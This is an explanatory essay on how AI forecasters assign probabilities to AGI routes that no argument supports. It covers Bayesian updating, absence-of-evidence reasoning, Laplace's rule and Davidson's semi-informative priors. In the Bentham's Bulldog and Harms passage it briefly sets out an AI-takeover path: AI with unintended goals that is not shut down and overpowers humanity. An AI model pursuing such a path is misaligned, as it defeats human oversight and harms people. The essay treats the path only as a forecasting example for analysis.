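# Assigning probabilities in AI forecasting to possibilities that no specific argument supports

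## What does it mean to give a probability to something nobody has argued for?

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach given levels of ability and what will follow. They draw on trends in computing power, test results, surveys of researchers and economic models, and they usually state their conclusions as probabilities. On some questions, these sources provide little or no evidence. One example is the probability that a method that is unknown today, or that appears only in a few obscure papers, will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) within seven years. AGI means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can.

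Nobody can describe an unknown method, so nobody can show step by step that it will work or that it will fail. People still estimate its probability. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, saw essentially no chance of any route leading to AGI by then. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes replied that a figure below 0.1% for a new method was far too confident and that "below 20%" would have been close enough.

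### Credences and how they change

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, written as a probability between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Some people doubt that such numbers mean anything for events that happen once or not at all. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing a white one is 40%. A sceptic can check that figure by drawing balls and counting them, but can't check a probability about the next AI method this way.

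Scott Alexander answered this complaint in 2024, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. People already call some events unlikely, and they need a way to say that a trip to Pluto by 2050 is very unlikely and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy much more so. A percentage does this with less confusion than a string of adverbs. Alexander also points out that when Samotsvety, a team of highly rated forecasters, calls things 17% likely, about 17% of them happen. Forecasters call this calibration. This second reply is better because it gives a way to check whether numbers like 17% are right. But showing calibration takes many similar forecasts whose outcomes are known, and very few questions about unknown AI methods have been resolved. Alexander accepts that people hold probabilities about AI less firmly than probabilities about Mars landings.

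The credence a person holds before taking some piece of evidence or argument into account is their prior. The rule for getting from a prior to a new credence is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then

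new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to the claim that some unknown or obscure method will lead to AGI within seven years. A small laboratory then demonstrates a program, built on a little-known method, that learns an unfamiliar computer game in as few attempts as a person needs. The forecaster judges such a result three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds therefore rise from 1:19 to 3:19, and the probability rises to 3/22, or about 14%. A second forecaster, who agrees about the likelihood ratio but started at 0.1%, ends up at about 0.3%. When evidence is this weak, most of the disagreement that remains after two people have seen it comes from their different starting probabilities.

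The demonstration in this example is evidence because it gives the forecaster a new fact about the world. A real case came in November 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that the AI developer Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. If a rival model had put the chance at 40%, this result would have raised its odds relative to theirs by a factor of at least ten. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning AI good enough that a company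 would choose it over the best human research team working without AI. By November, all of the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and they named METR's report as the largest single reason for the change.

An argument can reasonably change readers' credences even if it uses only facts they already had. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, summarised one such argument in *AI Timelines* in 2021. The "biological anchors" report estimates how much it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks humans do, and when that cost will fall far enough for someone to pay it. Karnofsky took from it a chance of about 50% that this will happen by 2055. Readers could have looked up estimates of the brain's computing power and the price of computing long before. The report combined them, and readers could reasonably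 change their credences as a result, although nothing in the world had changed. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing from an argument, because it would already have drawn every conclusion that the known facts allow. Real forecasters do learn from arguments, so it matters to them that some are missing.

### AGI, transformative AI and timelines

The probability of AGI depends heavily on how AGI is defined. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), neither man specified a definition or a test.

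Researchers disagree just as much. That same month the journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quoted Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who dates AGI to the first large language models, which were trained to predict the next word of a text but turned out to do many things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, whom Musser also interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system should be far more compact and learn better from far less reading. On Agüera y Arcas's definition, AGI is already here, so no new method can be the first to reach it. On something like Bach's, current methods may well fall short, and most of the probability could belong to an unknown method. The definition given at the start, roughly all the intellectual work people can do, is more demanding than Agüera y Arcas's and doesn't depend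 on how the system learns.

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky described it more loosely as AI that brings people into "a new, qualitatively different future". Such AI need not be general, since a system that did only scientific research might transform the world. A general system might also change little if it cost too much to run. Some forecasters now avoid the words "transformative" and "general" and pick narrower milestones. One milestone that Lifland and colleagues forecast is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Their individual probabilities that it arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

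A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AGI or transformative AI arrives, so the forecaster spreads 100% of the probability over all possible dates, including "never". Readers often mistake a timeline for a single date. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. To prevent misunderstandings, they added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year at the time of publication, while their medians, the dates with half of the probability on either side, were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median because arrival dates cannot lie in the past but can lie very far in the future, so the distribution usually peaks fairly early and has a long tail. Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that a single date is therefore not enough to plan with, and that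 people should use the whole distribution. Much of the probability for things nobody has thought of also tends to end up in the tail, whether or not the forecaster meant to put it there.

### Three ways to lack an argument

When someone objects that there is "no argument" for a possibility, they may have any of three situations in mind.

In the simplest case, people can state the possibility but nobody has given a reason for it. Take the claim that the first AGI will come from programs that breed other programs inside a quantum computer, and suppose that no researcher has ever made a case for this. A forecaster can understand the claim but has only general knowledge to weigh, such as how seldom a randomly chosen research idea works. Alexander would give the same 0.001% probability to the claim that vaccines cause autism and to the claim that drinking monkey blood does. Dozens of excellent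 studies support the figure for vaccines, while the figure for monkey blood rests only on the fact that nobody has ever proposed the link and that it would be strange if it were true. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends using the same number for both, since a probability describes the balance between outcomes and anyone who wants to know how much work went into it can ask. That is a fair account of what the number means, but the forecaster still has to find the number when there are no studies.

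A different situation arises when the possibility is missing from the list altogether. Philosophers call the hypothesis that none of the listed possibilities is true the catch-all. An example comes from a dispute about catastrophe from AI. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog divided the path to catastrophe into five stages:

- people build superintelligent AI (90%);
- ordinary training fails to give it the goals its makers intended (30%);
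- better methods fail as well (30%);
- nobody shuts the technology down after early warnings (40%);
- the AI is in fact able to overpower humanity (80%).

Each figure assumes that the earlier stages have happened, and the product is 2.6%. Max Harms, who works on giving AI the right goals, objected in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that disaster could happen without passing through these five stages. People might misuse an obedient AI, which the blogger had counted separately at 8%, or humanity might gradually lose its influence without any takeover. Harms then adds "unknown unknowns", and warns against assuming that anyone has identified every way human control could fail. The multiplication is correct, but it gives the probability of only one route. Someone who added the 8% for misuse and treated the total, about one in ten, as the whole risk would be giving a probability of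 zero to every route that nobody has identified.

In other cases, arguments exist, or probably exist, but the forecaster has not examined them. In 2022 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, published a long proposal for a kind of AI quite unlike a language model. A forecaster who has heard of the proposal but not read it has a stated possibility to consider, and arguments for it that are available to read. Alexander makes a related point about Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, who has put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI at 20%. Alexander treats that number as a pointer to reasons that anyone can find in Bengio's papers and interviews. Sometimes the forecaster does not even know whether the arguments exist. Karnofsky and his colleagues commissioned technical reports on when transformative AI might come, had outside experts review most of them, and found no fatal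 objection. Karnofsky still allowed that people he had not yet found might have devastating counterarguments and might think the subject too silly to engage with.

The question about a new AI method combines both situations. No specific argument supports the general possibility, but it includes methods that nobody has conceived, and so nobody can list, as well as methods that somebody has defended at length in a paper few people have read. Byrnes points out that a great many approaches other than language models have been in development for years or decades, and that few people have heard of them because they do not yet do anything impressive. A forecaster's credence about these approaches could change quite a lot after a month of reading. The forecaster could not learn from it what future papers will propose, but might get some idea of how often papers proposing new methods appear.

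### Why leaving a possibility out gives it a number anyway

A forecast implicitly covers possibilities that nobody has argued for, even if the forecaster would reasonably prefer to leave them out, because the probabilities of all arrival dates, together with "never", must sum to one. In 2021 Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. That left about a third for after 2100 or "never", although he did not say so. Similarly, a forecaster's total probability for AGI within seven years covers every route to AGI, including routes that never came up.

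Suppose a forecaster studies current methods carefully, concludes that they have a 60% chance of reaching AGI within seven years, and publishes 60% as the total chance of AGI by then. That total is right only if a new method has no chance in the other 40% of cases. If a new method would succeed in one in ten of those cases, the total is 60% + 0.4 × 10%, or 64%. If it would succeed in half of them, the total is 80%. The 10% and 50% are conditional credences, which assume that current methods have fallen short. The overall credence that current methods fall short and a new one succeeds is 4% or 20%. People who argue about such figures need to say which of the two they mean, as Byrnes did when he objected on the assumption that language models would not reach AGI.

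The table gives the total for three views of current methods. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Chance that current methods reach AGI within seven years | Total if a new method has no chance otherwise | Total if it has a 10% chance otherwise | Total if it has a 50% chance otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 37% | 65% |
| 60% | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| 95% | 95% | 95.5% | 97.5% |

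The probability given to unknown methods hardly changes the bottom row if the forecaster is nearly sure that current methods will succeed, but it can more than double the forecast of someone who doubts them, even though no argument supports it. Setting it above zero also means lowering other probabilities. Every percentage point given to a new method within seven years has to come from later dates or from "never", and the forecaster may have had reasons for the original figures.

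## Does the lack of an argument count against a possibility?

The lack of an argument for a claim should lower a forecaster's credence in it only when people would be more likely to have an argument by now if the claim were true than if it were false. This follows from Bayes' rule, with the lack of an argument as the observation.

Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to the claim that a new kind of AI will overtake language models within ten years. The forecaster asks colleagues for a specific argument, meaning a stated chain of reasons for this one development, and none of them has one. The forecaster thinks there was a 50% chance that none would have one if the claim is true, and an 80% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, which lowers the odds from 1:4 to 0.625:4 and the probability from 20% to about 13.5%.

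The 80% is not 100% because people also come up with persuasive arguments for false claims. If the colleagues had produced an argument, the same assumptions would have given a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.2 and raised the credence to about 38%. Anyone who would become more confident on hearing an argument has to become at least slightly less confident on finding none, because otherwise they could expect to become more confident just by asking around.

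How far the credence falls depends on the two chances. The figures below are invented, and the credence starts at 20% in every row.

| Chance that nobody has an argument if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96% | 0.99 | 19.8% |
| 50% | 80% | 0.625 | 13.5% |
| 5% | 80% | 0.06 | 1.5% |

A method that nobody has conceived belongs near the top row, because the lack of an argument for it is almost no evidence against it. The bottom row fits a well-known method that hundreds of specialists have studied for years, because if it worked, some of them would probably have worked out why. Forecasters can also count the lack of an argument twice. If the 20% came from how often ideas without supporting arguments have worked in the past, it already accounts for that lack, and forecasters should not lower it again.

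### When somebody has argued and failed to convince

The comments on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* include a dispute on this point. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The blogger called them overconfident. Harms, who works at the same institute, answered that it is "insane" to criticise an idea because the evidence for it is inconclusive, since the fault lies in the evidence and not in the idea.

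One commenter said that a lack of proof sounded very much like a fault in the idea. Harms asked the commenter to imagine someone before the invention of the telescope defending a wild idea with a convoluted philosophical argument. A listener who is listing points for and against the idea might put the argument under "for", or leave it out as too weak. But the listener should not write "lack of proof" under "against", because that describes the list and not the idea. If the listener gave the idea a 1% chance beforehand and still gives it about 1%, they disbelieve it because their prior is low.

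The commenter replied that a whole book is different, because its authors presumably chose their best arguments, so a reader who finds none of them convincing has learned something. Harms conceded that weak evidence counts against a claim that predicts strong evidence. For example, the lack of agreement about the danger would be a good reason to disbelieve someone who claimed that it is obvious. The same reasoning would apply to a theory that predicted that every AI as large as Anthropic's Claude would be openly sociopathic. But he denied that the book was anyone's best case, since its authors had deliberately kept it short and written it for the general public.

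Harms asked what the commenter's point would look like as a calculation. A careful reader might initially give a thesis a 20% probability. A short popular book might fail to convince that reader 60% of the time if the thesis is true and 70% of the time if it is false, so its failure would lower the probability to about 17.6%. A long technical treatise that answers every known objection might fail 30% of the time if the thesis is true and 80% of the time if it is false, so its failure would lower the probability from 20% to about 8.6%. The commenter is therefore right that a thesis becomes less likely when the best case for it fails to convince, though Harms is also right that the failure of an introduction is much weaker evidence.

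Harms also relies on an absence when he explains his pessimism by saying that he and his colleagues have spent many years looking for ways to make superintelligent AI safe and have found none. Other commenters disagreed about how much this proves. One suggested that researchers who are less worried than Yudkowsky place too much hope in unknown unknowns. Another thought it overconfident to go to 99% because every proposal one has considered seems to fail. A failed search is strong evidence that there is no solution only if the search would probably have found one, and a small group of people working on machines that don't yet exist could easily have missed one that exists.

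Participants in these debates sometimes say that priors are not arguments and are hard to turn into arguments. If one person starts at 50% for catastrophe from AI and another at 2%, they will still be far apart after hearing weak arguments. To make progress, they would have to explain their starting numbers, which may come from years of reading that neither can now reconstruct. Someone who says they have seen no good argument for a possibility often means that their prior for it is low, and the other person can fairly ask why.

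### Would the news have reached us?

People often reject a claim because they think they would have heard about it if it were true. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined this reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). His *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* gives a case where it works and one where it fails. A sports fan who has seen no report that the team traded its star player can reasonably conclude that it hasn't. But extreme poverty in the world had fallen greatly over two decades with little attention from reporters, and a friend of Goldberg's denied it on the grounds that he would have heard.

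Goldberg gives conditions under which the inference is reliable, and *The epistemology of absence-based inference* discusses them:

- some source covers the subject;
- the source is reliable, so that it would find out about the event and report it;
- enough time has passed for it to do so;
- it has in fact reported nothing;
- the person would have received the report.

Suppose someone claims that a laboratory has already found a new method that will lead to AGI within seven years. Many journalists and researchers cover AI, but they can't reliably report such a discovery if the laboratory keeps its research secret. Even an open laboratory may not yet have published a discovery it made last month. Most people would probably miss a published discovery too, since it might be in an obscure paper whose importance only a few specialists could see. The lack of public reports is therefore poor evidence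 that nobody has found such a method, though it is good evidence that no company is selling AGI made with one.

A laboratory's motives also affect how much its silence counts as evidence. According to *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, people often stay silent because they can't say what they want their audience to believe without violating a constraint, such as the need to be accurate. Their silence then suggests that they don't believe what they would like to say. For example, managers who are trying to raise money would want to announce a breakthrough. Suppose they would stay silent 20% of the time if they had one and 90% if they did not. An outsider who gave the breakthrough a 10% probability should lower it to about 2.4% after hearing nothing. Managers who mainly fear that rivals will copy them might stay silent 95% of the time with a breakthrough and 99% without one, so the outsider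 should lower the probability only to about 9.6%.

*Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (2020) describes how Goldberg's reasoning can tempt people to dismiss surprising claims with very little exchange of arguments. This saves a lot of time when coverage is good, but it works badly for the obscure research programmes that Byrnes has in mind. Forecasters who say they would have heard of a promising alternative to language models need some reason to think that such alternatives become widely known before they work.

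### The opposite mistake

Even if a lack of arguments is often weak evidence against a claim, the claim doesn't deserve serious attention just because nobody has refuted it. Giving it attention for that reason is the kind of mistake Yudkowsky calls "privileging the hypothesis". In his example, police have no clues about a murder in a town of a million people, and a detective proposes that they consider whether one particular resident, whom the detective names, did it. Nobody can show that this person is innocent, but nothing connects them with the crime either. Each resident starts with a probability of about one in a million, so bringing one of them to even odds would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million. Most of that evidence is needed just to single out one resident, and the detective has none.

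The commenter who argued with Harms made a similar objection. Harms's original example was a true idea, that the planets are worlds like ours and several have moons. The commenter pointed out that people before the telescope could just as well have said that the planets had vegetation, or different kinds of men. Someone who picked the right one of these ideas without evidence would have been lucky. Harms then replaced the example with an unspecified idea, because his point did not depend on whether the idea was true.

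Both of them can be right. The lack of an argument for moons leaves the credence roughly where it was, which for a detailed claim is usually very low. In AI forecasting, the probability depends heavily on how much the claim covers. Suppose there are 1,000 obscure approaches to AI, and a forecaster gives 10% to the claim that exactly one of them will lead to AGI. Each approach then has an average probability of 0.01%. The forecaster can truthfully say of each one that there is no reason to expect it to succeed, and still give 10% to the group. Yudkowsky's warning applies to someone who discusses one of the thousand as though it had the whole 10%, not to someone who reserves 10% for all of them together.

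### Can a new method reach AGI in seven years?

Bouchard's 2025 post is mostly about language models, but a short passage near the end discusses what might replace them. Bouchard expected a better kind of AI to appear eventually and thought there was no telling when. Even if someone discovered it soon, Bouchard thought it "extremely unlikely" to go from conception to working AGI within seven years. The post gives one reason, which concerns computing power. If AGI needs as much computation as a human brain, and if a commonly cited estimate of the brain's computation is right, running one AGI would take about as much computing power as one of the world's top three supercomputers. Large companies could pay for that, but most researchers with an untested idea could not. Bouchard acknowledged that estimates of the brain's computation vary a lot.

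Byrnes answered that AI had already advanced in ways almost anyone in 2018 would have called extremely unlikely. At that time, the best researchers could not build an AI that passed an eighth-grade science test. Within seven years, a method then found in one or two papers had attracted hundreds of billions of dollars and 40,000 papers, and AI built with it could pass doctoral exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Byrnes thought that a new method could develop even faster now, because researchers have far more computing power, better software and more experts to draw on. He also believes that the brain needs much less computation than today's language models, though he asked only that Bouchard be less certain that it does not.

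The commenter titotal doubted that these resources would carry over to a different method, since engineers have tuned them for current methods and a different one would run into different bottlenecks. Byrnes replied that tools for cloud and distributed computing, built in the early 2010s largely for other purposes, had later helped deep learning. Bouchard accepted this for general-purpose tools but not for software written specifically for deep learning.

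Bouchard also thought the comparison with 2018 failed whether or not language models lead to AGI. If they do, the whole process will probably have taken nine to fourteen years, since seven have already passed and people who expect AGI soon usually expect it to take another two to seven. If they don't, their history shows that a lot can happen in seven years, but not that seven years is enough to reach AGI.

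Byrnes said he had never offered a proof. He agreed that a new method's chance of getting from obscure papers to AGI in seven years is not above 90%, but said that Bouchard had given no reason to put it below 10%. He would start at about 50-50, because some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more. When Bouchard said that nobody can predict the content of future science, Byrnes replied that this doesn't justify a probability below 10%.

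Bouchard agreed that the complaint was reasonable and said the confidence came from an intuition formed by watching AI progress. Other examples suggest a slower pace. By Bouchard's dating, AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom, came 41 years after the invention in 1970 of backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks. The program AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016, 73 years after the first work on artificial neural networks. LeCun said in 2024 that his own plan, published in 2022, would need at least another decade and probably much more, which means at least twelve years from publication. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a 25% chance that researchers would "understand intelligence" by 2030, eight years after he co-wrote his own research plan.

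Bouchard added a reason beyond intuition. Sutton has said that fundamental AI research is hard to fund, so somebody may already have written the crucial paper, failed to get money for the next step, and taken a job building a language model for a drive-through restaurant.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about which point to measure the time from. Byrnes agreed that getting from the first obscure paper on a method to very powerful AI takes much longer than seven years. His claim was about the time from the last obscure paper, after which the results are too impressive to ignore. The 41 years before AlexNet mostly belong to the obscure period, so they are little evidence of how long the next period will last. The point about funding is also weaker once the results are impressive, because investors can see them too. But Bouchard had written about the time from conception, and the long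 delays are relevant to that.

The 2018 example shows that sounding absurd is a poor reason to give a possibility a very low probability. But Byrnes chose the method that won, so the example does not show how often an obscure method develops so quickly. Many other ideas that had only one or two papers in 2018 came to nothing. Bouchard admitted that Bouchard's own examples have a similar weakness, since the length of the delay depends on the chosen start and end points.

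Byrnes's 50-50 is also not his probability that a new method will produce AGI by 2032, because it assumes that the right method already exists in some obscure paper. Bouchard saw this and called the chance that the right method already exists "basically unknowable". But even a small chance is enough to cause trouble for Bouchard's overall forecast, which put AGI by 2032 well below 0.1%. If there is one chance in fifty that the right method exists, and a 50% chance that it then takes no more than seven years, this route alone has a probability of 1%. To stay below 0.1% while accepting the 50%, Bouchard would have to put the chance that the method exists below 0.2%. Neither an intuition nor a shortage of funding supports a figure that low. (Later models overtook some of the test results that Bouchard cited against language models, but this part of the dispute does not depend on them.)

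### When a forecast sounds too wild

Bouchard and Byrnes each expected the other to supply the reasons. Karnofsky had discussed this burden of proof in 2021, in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He noticed that many people, himself included at first, react to forecasts of transformative AI this century by thinking that the claim is wild and needs extremely good arguments.

Karnofsky suggests that people who react this way usually have in mind a simple view on which the claim looks very unlikely. For example, there are perhaps millions of start-ups, and almost none of them turn into Google. A founder who says that a start-up will be the next Google therefore starts from a low prior and has to explain what makes this company different, even if nobody can fault the founder's arguments. The burden of proof is the size of the likelihood ratio that the arguments must provide. It depends on which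 prior one accepts, and Karnofsky considers several.

The prior that had troubled Karnofsky most came from counting centuries. He gave 15% to 30% to the claim that this is the most important century in history. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, a randomly chosen century has a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 of being the most important, and far less if civilisation lasts for billions of years. Karnofsky replied that in such a long future, people alive today would be among the earliest, which makes it more plausible that their time is decisive. If there is a 10% chance that humanity will launch a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being when it happens.

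That still leaves a large gap, as Karnofsky acknowledged. Getting from 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes a likelihood ratio of about 180, and getting to 30% takes about 430. He pointed to facts that make the present unusual. For example, the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and people began trying to build AI less than a century ago. These facts narrow the gap, but he did not calculate by how much.

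Other people object that researchers have tried for decades to build such AI and failed. Karnofsky answered that a few decades of failure are weak evidence when nobody knows whether the task takes decades or millennia. He cited an estimate, based on little more than the amount of effort so far, that gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2060. His own estimate for transformative AI by that date was about 50%.

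Karnofsky took the objection from economic growth more seriously. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, whereas the AI he had in mind might make it grow by 100% a year or more. If that were close, growth should be speeding up, but in rich countries it was not. He said this made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. But he replied that growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of human history, and that a model extending this pattern reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The model fits the industrial revolution badly, and researchers disagree about whether the data show steady acceleration, so the long history weakens the objection but doesn't support any particular date.

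Karnofsky disputed the claim that enthusiasts have always promised AI soon. He cited a review of past forecasts, which found that hopes for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, while the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. One period of excessive optimism is some reason for caution, but much less than an unbroken series of failures would be. Karnofsky disclosed that Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to run, had produced this review and some of the other analyses he relied on.

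One version of the reaction is that many people believe their own cause is hugely important, and most of them must be wrong. Karnofsky answered that people have to check whether a given claim has better arguments or more trustworthy supporters than the rest. Another version is that a claim needs a consensus of experts before it can be taken seriously. He replied that no field of experts studied when transformative AI would arrive, so there was no consensus for or against his forecast. In Goldberg's terms, the subject lacked a reliable source whose silence would be evidence. Karnofsky also accepted that some people would still feel that the whole idea is too wild, whatever he said.

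His more general complaint was that such rules are too broad. If some century really is the most important, people living in it who reject every wild-sounding claim will reject the true one. This alone does not make the rules bad, since they may be wrong in only one century out of a thousand. They become a problem when people refuse to change their minds without overwhelming evidence, and Karnofsky warned that such evidence may not exist when they need it. For example, Byrnes guesses that once a new AI method is openly solving problems that language models cannot, very powerful AI may be two years away or less. If he is right, people who wait for such a demonstration before raising their credence will have very little time to act.

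## What starting number can be given when no argument bears on the question?

The oldest answer is the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when nothing favours one over another. This works for a die, because everyone agrees that it has six sides, but it fails when people can divide the possibilities in different ways. Byrnes started at about 50-50 on whether AGI would arrive less or more than seven years after the right method appears in some obscure paper. Someone who listed three possibilities (less than seven years, seven to fourteen, more than fourteen) could just as well have started at one in three for each.

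The same thing happens with timelines. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 is sure that AGI will arrive within a hundred years but has no idea when. If she treats every year as equally likely, she gives each year 1% and the next ten years 10%.

The forecaster could also start from the amount of computing needed to train an AGI. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses an estimate of 10⁴¹ operations for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, which might serve as an upper limit. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁷ operations, fourteen powers of ten remain, and a forecaster who has no idea which will be enough gives each about 7%. If the largest run grows a thousandfold in the next ten years, it will cover three of the fourteen, so the chance of AGI in that time is 3/14, or 21%, though the forecaster has no better reason for 21% than for 10%.

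Spreading probability evenly over the amounts themselves, instead of over powers of ten, gives a third answer. Nearly all the numbers up to 10⁴¹ are far larger than 10³⁰, so the chance that 10³⁰ operations are enough comes out at about one in a hundred billion. Most people would reject that and go back to powers of ten. They would be right, but they would be relying on a judgement that the answer could be of almost any order of magnitude, not on the principle of indifference.

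### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied indifference to the unknown chance of an event, treating every possible value of that chance as equally likely. He asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. Using the past frequency as the probability gives 100%, which is far too confident after only three sunrises, and the same method gives zero for AGI because it has never arrived.

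Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that this chance is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For AGI, the unknown is the chance p that a year of research succeeds. We can represent p as a random point on a line from 0 to 1, and each year as another random point on that line. A year succeeds if its point lands below p, which happens with probability p.

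If n years in a row have failed, all of their points landed above p, so p is the lowest of n + 1 random points. Each point is equally likely to be the lowest, so this had a probability of 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, n + k failures in a row have a probability of 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that k more years fail after n have failed, which is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next k years is therefore

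k / (n + k + 1).

If something has not happened in n years, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next year, and m/(n + m + 1) that it will happen in the next m years. Researchers usually date the field of AI to a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. The rule then gives a chance of 16/81, or about 20%, that AGI would arrive in the 16 years to the end of 2036.

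Davidson worked out this figure and then rejected it. Before any research has happened, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year, 91% within the first ten years, and more than 98% by 2020. But people already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. The results for those early years also depend on the unit of time. Counting in months instead of years raises the chance for the first decade from 91% to 99%, and counting in two-year steps lowers it to 83%.

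The forecaster Nuño Sempere defended Laplace's rule in the comments on Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). He pointed out that the unit of time soon stops mattering: if AGI is ruled out until 2028, the rule gives about 10% for the years up to 2036 whether one counts in days or in years. He also noted that the Dartmouth researchers were hopeful enough to expect a significant advance from ten people working for two months. Davidson agreed about the unit, but replied that it stops mattering only after so long that the rule would already have made AGI nearly certain. He accepted the Dartmouth optimism as some reason for a higher starting number, though not one as high as 50%.

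Laplace's rule is also the basis for the common rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Davidson's counterexample is a building that has stood for a month. People don't expect it to come down after another month, because they know how long buildings usually last.

### Starting lower

Davidson's remedy is to choose the chance of success in the first year, which he calls the first-trial probability, instead of letting Laplace's rule fix it at one half. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, since it uses a little general knowledge but nothing about how AI works. If the first-trial probability is 1/m, the chance for the next year after n failures is 1/(m + n). The chance that the next k years all fail is a product in which almost everything cancels, and it leaves

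chance of success in the next k years = k / (m + n + k − 1).

Setting m to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Setting it to 300 gives a 16/379 chance of success by 2036, or about 4%. For any m, there is an even chance of success within the first m − 1 years. The table shows the chances for different values of m.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years of research | Chance per year after 64 failures | Chance by 2036, seen from 2020 |
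|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1/1,064 | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 1/3,064 | 0.5% |

The third column quantifies Karnofsky's point that a few decades of failure can be weak evidence. After 64 years of failure, a forecaster who began at 1/2 is down to 1/66, but one who began at 1/1,000 has barely moved. A forecaster who gives 1% for 2036 therefore has to justify it mainly by a belief they could have held in 1956, that AGI would probably take many centuries, rather than by the failures so far.

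Forecasters also choose, separately from the starting number, how fast failures lower the estimate. The formula above treats the starting number as though it came from one imaginary success and m − 1 imaginary failures. Using more imaginary successes with the same first-trial probability represents a firmer opinion, which failures change more slowly. For example, a forecaster who starts at 1/100 with one imaginary success falls to 1/150 after fifty failures. With ten imaginary successes the estimate falls only to 1/105, and with a tenth of one it falls to 1/600. Davidson found both of these last two results unreasonable and used between a half and one imaginary success. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, varying the number within that range changes the forecast for 2036 by less than one percentage point.

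### Where the first number comes from

The result depends almost entirely on m, which Davidson set using four reference classes, or groups of past cases that resemble the one in question.

He most trusted the comparison with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. He listed eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, so his cautious reading was a 25% chance within a hundred years of effort, which corresponds to a starting number of 1/300. His optimistic reading was a 50% chance within fifty years, or a starting number of about 1/50. He thought anything below 1/3,000 was hard to defend.

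He used transformative technologies to set an upper limit. If history contains two developments that changed work and society as much as AGI would, and if such developments become more frequent as technology advances faster, the chance of another in any one year is about 1/130. The chance of AGI in particular must be lower. He also checked that his method would not predict too many other transformative technologies. He supposed that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten of them, and he expected fewer than one to arrive every twenty years, which suggested a limit of about 1/100.

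The best data came from mathematics. The research group AI Impacts had found that a notable unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year. But Davidson gave this reference class the least weight because he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

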